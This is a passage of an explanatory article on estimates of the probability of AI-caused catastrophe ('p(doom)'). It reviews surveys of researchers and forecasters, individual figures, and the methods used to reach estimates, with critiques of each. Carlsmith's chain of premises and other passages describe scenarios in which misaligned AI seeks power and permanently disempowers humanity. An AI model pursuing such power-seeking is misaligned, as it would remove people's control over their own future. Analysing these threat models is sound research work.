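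The organisers also asked where the field should put more or less effort, on a scale from −2 to +2. Respondents most clearly favoured more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state (+0.78). They leaned slightly towards less work on takeovers by misaligned AI (−0.14), mostly because of respondents who thought it more likely than not that AI able to do nearly all jobs would arrive after 2032. Asked to choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, respondents favoured advocacy, policy and governance, and pressure on companies. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen.

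A critic objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook and, before polling them, had given them widely read memos urging more attention to human takeovers. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading them. The critic also noted that the question was ambiguous. Some people may have marked everything "more" because they wanted the whole field to grow, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and so had to mark something down. A score just below zero is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous respondents think misaligned AI is.

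One explanation for the gap between specialists and other researchers is that most AI researchers do not know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by surveying 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited. Respondents rated their familiarity with various concepts and their agreement with nine statements, but were not asked for a probability. Only 21% had a fair or good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Within that group, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. People familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, were also less likely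 to think that humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI (15% against 41%).

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. About 9% of the sample were also safety researchers, most of them from a single AI safety fellowship. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23.

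Another part of the survey counts against Field's explanation. Participants read a short passage, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Some read an account of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and others read a vivid scenario of the near future or an ordinary magazine article that did not mention existential risk. None of the passages changed their opinions much. A few minutes' reading may be too little to change an expert's mind, but if ignorance of the basic case were the main obstacle, reading it should have had some effect. More than three-quarters of the sample already agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people can take the subject seriously without knowing its terms.

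An hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026 had a clearer effect on a different audience. Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put objections to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after. Kestin and Soares adapted the first AI Impacts question, but told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", and offered seven ranges to choose from. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as 50% and 70%. The mean, calculated from the ranges' midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

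These figures are not directly comparable with the AI authors' 5%, because the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and were estimating the risk if nobody intervened. The answer ranges may also have influenced their estimates, since 40–60% was the middle of the seven options. The change after the talk is more informative, although there was no comparison group and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

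Before the event, people's familiarity with the arguments did not correlate significantly with their estimates. Afterwards, people less familiar with the arguments gave higher estimates, because their estimates had moved the most. So in this audience, unlike in Field's sample, the people who already knew the arguments were not the most worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better placed to appreciate the objections, such as the possibility that language models learn human values from human text, but two people are too few to establish a trend.

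### Forecasters

The lowest estimates come from people chosen for their skill at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists argued with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The median chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among AI specialists.

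The tournament's 0.38% covers only extinction, while the AI authors' 5%, with which it is often compared, also covers disempowerment. Comparing the two groups within the tournament is fairer because they answered the same questions. The specialists' estimates were still about eight times as high as the forecasters' for extinction and six times as high for mass death. Estimates also varied widely within each group. Even without the highest and lowest 5% of all participants, and the seven people who said exactly zero, estimates of extinction ran from about one in a million to 37%.

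The institute then tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that paired sceptics, most of them superforecasters, with worried specialists, 22 people in all. The worried group gave a median of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other. The two groups also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers should reduce their disagreement. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

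The two groups disagreed far less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI will cause a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.12% to 30% partly because the deadline is longer and partly because this event is much broader than an existential catastrophe. They did not think AI was harmless, but they thought a sudden, final disaster in this century was very unlikely.

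More recent forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people, over 800 million, within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert estimate is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates are 5% and 10%. A person's overall estimate should fall between the two, depending on how likely they think each kind of progress is.

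The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament gave 12% to a catastrophe of this size, so the 2026 experts were less worried even when assuming rapid progress. But the two groups were different people, so the later figures do not show that anyone changed their mind. Since extinction would also kill more than 10% of people, an expert's estimate of extinction cannot be higher than these figures. Their estimate of an AI takeover could be higher, because most people might survive one.

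The superforecasters on the panel gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. But many forecasters doubted that the harm would reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first, so their estimates depend on how governments respond as well as on AI itself.

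A low bar for "catastrophic" can make a survey sound more alarming than it is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see the group's results and answer again. It counted more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic. Its 272 experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% from competition between developers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 18 of the 24 risks came out above 10%. These figures are not estimates of p(doom), because humanity could recover from any of the harms that counted as catastrophic. Adding them together would also count some disasters several times.

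*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers to the first AI Impacts question from 241 AI models, five times each. Nearly all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. More expensive models gave higher estimates. Newer models agreed with each other more but did not give higher estimates. The models learned from text that includes human estimates of p(doom) and the arguments behind them, so their 10% is better treated as evidence of what people have written than as an independent forecast.

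### Estimates by individuals

Lists of well-known people's estimates circulate more widely than any survey. The figures below come from things these people said or wrote themselves.

| Person | Estimate | Of what | When and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Under 1% | Existential catastrophe | 2023, on X |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction within 30 years | December 2024, BBC Radio 4 |
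| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" | July 2023, Australia's ABC |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Things going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | October 2023, Logan Bartlett Show |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe | 2024, on X |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | No figure | Everyone dying if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | 2025, in his book with Soares |

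LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio give estimates at least ten times LeCun's, so deep knowledge of the technology does not settle the question. Hinton said in 2024 that his own reasoning put the risk above 50%, but that he lowered his estimate to 10–20% because other people he respected were less worried.

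Most of these figures are less exact than they look in a table. *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*, a website that collects such statements, quotes Amodei as saying that his chance "might be somewhere between" the two numbers. LeCun gave only an upper limit, and Hubinger later gave only a lower one. Field reports LeCun's "under 1%" as "effectively zero", though a 0.9% chance of extinction would be a serious risk. Yampolskiy has said both 99% and 99.99%, but justifying the higher figure would take evidence about a hundred times as strong as justifying the lower one.

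The people on these lists also do not represent any wider group, because journalists and podcast hosts ask for a p(doom) from people who are famous, run AI companies or have already said something striking about the risk. Researchers who would answer 3% and say little more about it rarely appear, although half of the AI authors who answered the first question in 2023 gave 5% or less.

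## How estimates are reached and how far the methods can be trusted

Most people who give a p(doom) never publish their reasoning, and Grey and Segerie note that there is no standard method for calculating one. Of the few who have explained their estimates, some multiply the probabilities of the steps leading to a catastrophe. Others average over rival views of how dangerous AI is, or start from their own figure and move it towards other people's. Where people know nothing, they often assume even odds. All of these methods involve choices that can make the estimate several times higher or lower.

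### Multiplying stages

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report on whether power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The report covers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith divided the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

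| Carlsmith's premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
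| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported a result of about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to over 10%. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay on uncertainty in such models, points out that he does not seem to have published which premises had changed. He never claimed much precision. High-end guesses for every premise gave a total of about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was considering.

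Bentham's Bulldog reached his 2.6% in a similar way, by listing five things that could save humanity. He gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence, a 70% chance that ordinary training produces an aligned one, a 70% chance that better methods work if ordinary training does not, a 60% chance that people shut down a misaligned system after a near miss, and a 20% chance that a superintelligence could not defeat humanity anyway. Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.026.

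He used the same arithmetic against people who are nearly certain of doom. If each of five stages has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that all five go wrong is only 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). At 80% each, it is 33%. To be 95% sure of a five-stage story, a person has to be about 99% sure of every stage.

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". Harms, who thinks Bentham's Bulldog committed it, quotes Yudkowsky's three reasons why a chain of stages tends to give an estimate that is too low.

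One problem with multiplying the chances of each stage is that people do not change their minds enough as they imagine passing each one. The usual example is the statistician Nate Silver's breakdown of Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into a series of hurdles. A candidate who has cleared the first few is much stronger than expected, so the rest should look easier for him. Failures of AI safety might be linked in the same way. If two safeguards each have a 30% chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail 9% of the time. But if both fail whenever alignment is hard and both work whenever it is easy, they fail together 30% of the time. Bentham's Bulldog says he allowed for the earlier failures, but he gave better alignment methods a 70% chance of working after ordinary training had failed, the same chance he had given ordinary training. If the failure of ordinary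 training guaranteed that better methods would fail too, his total would be 8.6%.

Another reason is that a chain describes one route to disaster and there may be others. Harms mentions humans using an aligned AI as a weapon (which Bentham's Bulldog counted separately), a single rogue system holding humanity hostage while most other systems behave well, a slow loss of human influence through competition, and dangers nobody has thought of. Carlsmith agreed that his premises missed some routes, such as the possibility that someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for these, and he doubted that they made up close to half of the risk. Even if they did, his 5% would only become 10%.

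The third reason is that people avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages. Someone who knows nothing about the stages and gives each one 50% gets 12.5% with three stages and 1.6% with six. Soares made this complaint about Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), and preferred a three-premise version that Carlsmith had put in an appendix. Bentham's Bulldog had argued in his own favour that five stages at 50% each give about 3%. Harms considered this a clear case of the fallacy, because the 3% comes from the number of stages and not from anything known about AI.

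Soares also thinks that the steps in the chain should be conditions for survival rather than for catastrophe. Posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he described most possible outcomes as ruinous and put the chance of ruin above 90%. Someone who gives each of three independent steps a 50% chance will put the risk at 12.5% if catastrophe requires all three, but at 87.5% if survival does. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model "conjunctive" if every condition must hold before catastrophe occurs, and "disjunctive" if any one of several conditions is enough. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland raised a related worry that Carlsmith might push people towards low answers by asking whether humanity would avoid a catastrophe. Lifland would rather ask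 whether humanity would reach a state in which catastrophe had become extremely unlikely.

Carlsmith replied that some stories do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that a man will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him, shortly after he wins the lottery, the right response is to multiply the probabilities. Stating the prediction as a single claim would hide the steps without making the outcome any more likely. He also doubted that survival needs everything on a list like Soares's, since humanity might survive even with a fairly incompetent research community if alignment turned out to be easy.

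The inputs seem to matter more than the method. When Soares put his own probabilities into the three-premise version, the same multiplication gave 77%, which he thought was still a little low.

| Premise (all by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use | 35% | 95% |
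| Misaligned ones disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 77% |

The two men's estimates differ by a factor of 1.3 on whether the technology will arrive, 2.7 on alignment and 4.75 on whether a misaligned system would win. The chain is therefore quite good for finding where they disagree, even though its total should not be trusted.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* includes a small test of the size of the bias. It asked 42 people interested in AI risk for a probability at each of Carlsmith's stages, assuming that advanced AI is invented, and for a direct estimate of catastrophe from an AI out of human control. The average answers for the stages multiply to 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%. Among the 14 who called themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Multiplying the stages gave a lower result, as Yudkowsky would predict, but only by about a fifth for the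 whole group and a quarter for the experts. Respondents saw all the questions together and may have tried to be consistent, so the bias could be larger when someone estimates only the stages.

### Averaging over rival models

A person may also be unsure which overall picture of AI is right. In one, alignment is a hard but ordinary engineering problem, and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In another, nobody knows how to approach alignment, and the risk is 38%. Someone who finds the two equally plausible should put the risk at 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 38% = 20%, although neither picture implies a risk close to that.

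Averaging tends to pull extreme estimates towards the middle. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of someone who starts at 1%, then comes to think there is a 90% chance that 1% is the right figure, an 8% chance that the right figure is zero, and a 2% chance that it is 30%. The weighted average is 1.5%. Most of the doubt was about whether 1% was too high, yet the estimate rose because it had far more room to rise than to fall. Doubt should lower an estimate of 99% for the same reason.

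Yudkowsky does not accept that doubts about a model should do much to lower a very high estimate of doom. As Bentham's Bulldog reports his view, errors in a model usually make things worse. If engineers' calculations already show that a rocket will fail, and they have made a mistake somewhere, it is unlikely to be the one mistake that makes the rocket fly perfectly. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the case for doom is more like a general argument that space flight is impossible than a set of detailed calculations about a particular rocket, and that someone with such an argument should mostly worry that the argument itself is wrong. This reply is the stronger argument as long as alignment theory remains far less developed than rocket engineering. A detailed and well-tested account of why alignment fails would strengthen Yudkowsky's side.

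The main objection to an average is that it hides the spread. Suppose catastrophe takes two steps, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%. If the four combinations are equally likely, the possible risks are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, but in three cases out of four the risk is below 10%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applies this reasoning to all six of Carlsmith's stages and concludes that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. The essay acknowledges that this result depends on catastrophe needing every stage. The same reasoning also implies that if the risk is not low, it is probably much higher than the average.

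For a bet made today, the 25% is still the right credence. The spread matters when there is time to find out more. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* recommends spending less effort on estimating when advanced AI will arrive and more on finding out whether alignment is easy, since the answer would best separate the low-risk cases from the high-risk ones.

People also disagree about how to take the average. In the example of the two pictures, the ordinary mean gives 20%, while the geometric mean of the odds, found by multiplying the odds together and taking the square root, gives 10%. In the discussion of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, one commenter thought the essay far too confident that a geometric mean was correct, and its author granted that there was a reasonable case for simple means. If the two pictures are rival hypotheses and exactly one is true, the ordinary mean is correct under the rules of probability.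 In a hundred such situations, fifty would carry a 2% risk and fifty a 38% risk, so we would expect 1 + 19 = 20 catastrophes. The geometric mean is easier to justify when the figures are the opinions of people who have seen different evidence.

### Adjusting for other people's views

Other people's estimates are evidence too, especially if those people know more or have better track records. Hinton lowered his own estimate for this reason. The blogger Liam Robins did the same with explicit arithmetic, and his two attempts show how much the result depends on the formula.

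Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, considered eleven claims that might let a person reject AI doom and gave a probability to most of them. This produced an inside-view estimate, based only on his own reasoning, of 30.63%. He thought this was too high, so he multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments did not act as if they were in danger. Together, these factors multiply the estimate by 0.09, which reduces it to 2.76%. In a 2026 follow-up article, he gave the original figures as 37.5% and 3.38%, which also differ by a factor of 0.09.

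Robins called these factors Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, and he had multiplied the probability. The difference is small at low probabilities and grows as the probability rises. Multiplying a probability of 37.5% by 0.09 gives 3.4%, but 37.5% is odds of 0.6, and multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.054, which is a probability of 5.1%. One commenter also pointed out that Robins's method could only give an answer between 0% and 9%, so a person whose arguments made doom certain would still have reported 9%.

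The evidence behind the factor of 0.2 was also weaker than he thought. It came from the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, and, as another commenter noted, the institute had picked them because they were sceptical. The project also defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. An AI takeover that left a few million people alive in a working economy would not have counted as one.

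In the follow-up, Robins concluded that this whole approach had been wrong. He dropped the adjustment for failed prophecies because most of them came from cranks and zealots rather than leading scientists talking about their own field. He dropped the adjustment for developers and governments because people can see a risk and go ahead anyway. He still used the superforecasters' median of 0.88%, but now averaged it with his own inside view, which had risen to 42.22%. He gave the superforecasters 60% of the weight, so his new estimate was 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

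Very little of that rise came from news about AI, since his new inside view would have given 3.8% under the old factors. The new formula is not obviously right either. Robins admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Applying the same weights to the logarithms of the odds gives about 5%. In addition, the 0.88% was an estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is not the event he was estimating.

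No rule determines how far people should move their estimates towards those of others they partly trust. If everyone moves, the estimates will converge even if no one has learned anything about AI, and a later reader may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a forum post that mostly supports asking people for their estimates, lists such cascades among the bad effects of asking. Publishing both an inside-view estimate and an adjusted one, as Robins did, at least lets readers avoid counting the same opinion twice.

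### Treating ignorance as a coin flip

Under the principle of indifference, someone who sees no reason to favour any outcome gives them all the same probability. This works for dice because everyone agrees on the list of outcomes, but there is no agreed list for the future of AI. If the outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the probability of catastrophe is 50%. If they are extinction, survival without power, and a future that humans control, it is 67%, because the first two both count as catastrophes. A respondent who was indifferent among the five outcomes in the AI Impacts survey would have given the worst one 20%.

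The same problem affects quantities. Suppose someone knows only that superintelligence will take between 2 and 20 years. If every length of time in that range is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it arrives within 11 years. The same person could express the same knowledge as a speed, saying that developers will cover on average between 5% and 50% of the distance from today's AI to superintelligence each year. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance of arrival within 11 years is 91%.

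So ignorance alone does not support 50% or any other number. Robins similarly writes that the difficulty of predicting the future counts against figures below 1% and above 99%, but gives no reason to prefer any particular figure in between. Assigning 50% to each stage of a chain doesn't solve the problem, because the answer then depends on how many stages someone happened to list.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a more basic difficulty. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 about uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. With advanced AI, people may not even be able to list the events, and standard probability theory needs events that someone can describe and that do not overlap. Adding "anything else" always completes the list and makes the mathematics work, but it doesn't help anyone decide how likely "anything else" is.

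### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments relying on AI forecasts. They accept that people may assign probabilities to unique events, and they do not object to forecasts made as an academic exercise or to help companies. But they argue that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a state that restricts AI because of a probability must be able to explain where that probability came from. They see only three ways to do so.

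A forecaster could base an estimate on similar past cases, as insurers do with drivers. Insurers' estimates might vary by a fifth or so depending on which past drivers they count. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these helps estimate whether someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which is what forecasters are most unsure about. The choice of cases can also determine the estimate. A commenter on Robins's post inferred from the distribution of deaths in wars and epidemics that human extinction is orders of magnitude less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity within a year. That inference is fair for wars and epidemics, but it applies to AI only if AI kills people in much the same way.

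A forecaster could instead use a tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor know of nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns are how technology will progress and how it will be governed.

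That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record may not justify trusting it, because skill at predicting elections need not carry over to an event so unlike elections. They add that the usual scoring methods barely penalise forecasters who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the exact forecaster scores better.

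This last argument is weaker than it looks, because those huge numbers come from mixing a few rare events in with many ordinary ones. A test made up of rare events would work much faster. Someone who gave 1% to each of a thousand unrelated events whose true probability was one in a million would expect ten of them to happen, and would almost certainly see none. The objection that skill may not carry over from one subject to another is harder to answer, since a good record on rare floods and bank failures would still be little evidence of skill at forecasting superintelligence.

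Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published figures are probably too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They know of reasons for bias in the other direction but do not discuss them, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That principle is about who has to justify a policy, so it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

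Critics revived the argument after Hubinger's post in September 2026. Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She contrasted it with the chance of rain, which rests on physics and centuries of records, and thought surveys do not help because combining many baseless numbers gives one baseless number. That would be true if the respondents knew nothing, but averaging does reduce the error if each of them knows a little and they do not all make the same mistake. Nobody has shown how far AI researchers share the same mistakes.

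Harford approached the question through the work of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied superforecasters. Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions was to define the event, set a deadline and wait. This is of little use for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check them if it happened. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. People would survive the smaller disasters and could check the forecasts. Astronomers do something similar with asteroids, but it would take a further argument to show that small AI disasters and very large ones have the same causes.

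Harford's other point applies even to a perfect estimate. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked what kind of machine would supply it. Even with an exactly correct forecast, they could have failed to foresee laptops and games consoles. Similarly, someone could have an accurate p(doom) without knowing what the catastrophe would look like or how to prevent it.

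### What the critics' own advice assumes

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that they make probability judgements too. She noted that they expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, and asked by how much. She also asked which range they mean when they recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". One reader of their essay similarly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

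Decisions reveal judgements about probability even when nobody states them. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a precaution that would certainly prevent a $100 billion loss. If it refuses, and cares only about the expected cost, it is acting as though the chance of that loss is below 1%. Allowing AI development to continue is also a decision, so doing nothing is not neutral even if the government refuses to name a probability. But a decision of this kind implies only an upper or lower limit on the probability, not an exact figure such as 0.3%.

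Hickman also argues that a judgement can be useful without a clear set of past cases. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. *Foreign Policy* published an article the same day saying that it probably would not. The Metaculus figure reached 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of forecasters combining scattered evidence, but it does less to answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics and doubt that the skill carries over to AI.

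Numbers also make mistakes easier to find, including one in Hickman's example. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. But a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand contributes one in a hundred thousand to the current risk, ten times the sceptic's total. The inconsistency would have been hidden if the sceptic had said only that the risk was "negligible", that the attack was "unlikely", and that they would be "more concerned" after it.

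A very rough estimate is enough for many purposes. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes using one to decide how to talk to employees of AI companies. It argues that a person who answers below 1% has probably not heard the main arguments, and that a person who answers 80% should be discussing what to do. A commenter adds that below 1%, 20% and above 90% are hugely different positions, and that one quick question is enough to tell them apart. The author, who puts the risk at about 80%, admits to being badly calibrated on such questions. An answer tells a listener where the speaker stands, but it is not evidence that the speaker is right.

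Subjective probabilities are also less unusual than the critics suggest. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that risk specialists often use them when frequencies cannot capture what an assessor does not know. A p(doom) of 10% is legitimate in the same sense, but a government that cites it still has to explain why one person's beliefs should count.

### Imprecise credences

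Some philosophers would represent such beliefs with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A person with an imprecise credence of 2% to 38% in AI catastrophe regards every figure in that range as compatible with the evidence and does not favour any of them. Averaging two equally plausible estimates of 2% and 38% would instead give a single figure of 20%. A range can also distinguish knowing that two outcomes are equally likely from having no reason to favour either. Someone who knows a coin is fair has a credence of exactly 50% in heads, while someone handed a bent coin may have no more reason to expect heads than tails but might reasonably say "between 20% and 80%".

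Precise and imprecise credences can lead to different bets. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the event happens. A person with a precise credence of 20% should buy the ticket below 20 cents and sell it above that. A person with a credence of 2% to 38% will buy below 2 cents and sell above 38 cents, but may decline to do either at prices in between. This weakens the argument that every decision reveals a probability, since someone who turns down both sides of a bet at 20 cents has revealed little.

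The ends of a range are as hard to justify as a single number. Nobody can say why a range of 2% to 38% should stop at 38% and not at 45%. New evidence may not narrow the range either. If people at both ends agree that an event is four times as probable if catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise, and the event happens, 2% becomes 8% and 38% becomes 71%, so the range widens. Narrowing it requires evidence about which picture of AI is right.

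A range can also fail to settle what to do. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%, every figure from 2% to 38% supports it. If it is worth taking only when the risk is above 10%, only part of the range supports it, while the person who averaged and got 20% would take it. Someone with an imprecise credence then needs a further rule, such as preparing for the highest figure in the range, and people disagree about which rule to use.

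Some sceptics recommend something close to this approach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that where nobody can estimate the probability of extinction precisely, researchers can still ask which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment, and which measures work across the plausible conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates, but they also require that a policy do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, which tests it only at the bottom of the range. The reader who objected to their confidence about restrictions asked whether a policy should also have to do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high.

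## Whether an intermediate estimate is coherent

Critics may say that an estimate of 20% makes no sense, whichever of these methods produced it, but they mean different things by this. Some suspect that a moderate estimate breaks the rules of probability. Others think that alignment is either hard or easy, so the right answer must be close to 0% or 100%. People with moderate estimates also tend to revise them, which can suggest that they never had good reasons for the old ones. Critics on both sides also ask what the world would have to be like for disaster to be unlikely but still a real possibility.

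### What the axioms of probability rule out

The axioms of probability require each of a person's credences to lie between 0 and 1. They also require a credence of 1 in any tautology, such as "either somebody will build a superintelligence or nobody will". And if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. So a person's credences in catastrophe and in no catastrophe must add up to 1.

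The best-known argument for obeying the axioms, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that breaking them exposes a person to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. In a simple example from a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. This person will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends $1.02 to get $1. The encyclopedia's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct such a set of bets whenever someone's betting odds break an axiom. It also reports the converse, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955, that if the odds obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. A person who gives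 catastrophe 20% and its absence 80% therefore can't be Dutch-booked, and the same is true of a person who gives catastrophe 0.1% or 99% and its absence the remainder.

The probability axioms only rule out combinations of credences. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that somebody builds superintelligence, a 60% chance that it is misaligned if somebody does, and an 80% chance that a misaligned superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe. These imply a risk of at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%, since other routes to catastrophe can only add to it. If the same researcher gives a p(doom) of 10%, that contradicts the other three estimates. A bookmaker could buy a ticket from the researcher for 10 cents that pays a dollar after any AI catastrophe, and sell the researcher a ticket for 33.6 cents that pays a dollar only if misaligned superintelligence is the cause. The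 researcher loses 23.6 cents if there is no catastrophe, and also if misaligned superintelligence causes one, because the two payouts cancel out. If AI causes a catastrophe in some other way, the researcher loses a further dollar.

The researcher could resolve the contradiction by raising the 10% or lowering one of the parts. The contradiction doesn't show which number is wrong, so the researcher would have to think about AI to decide.

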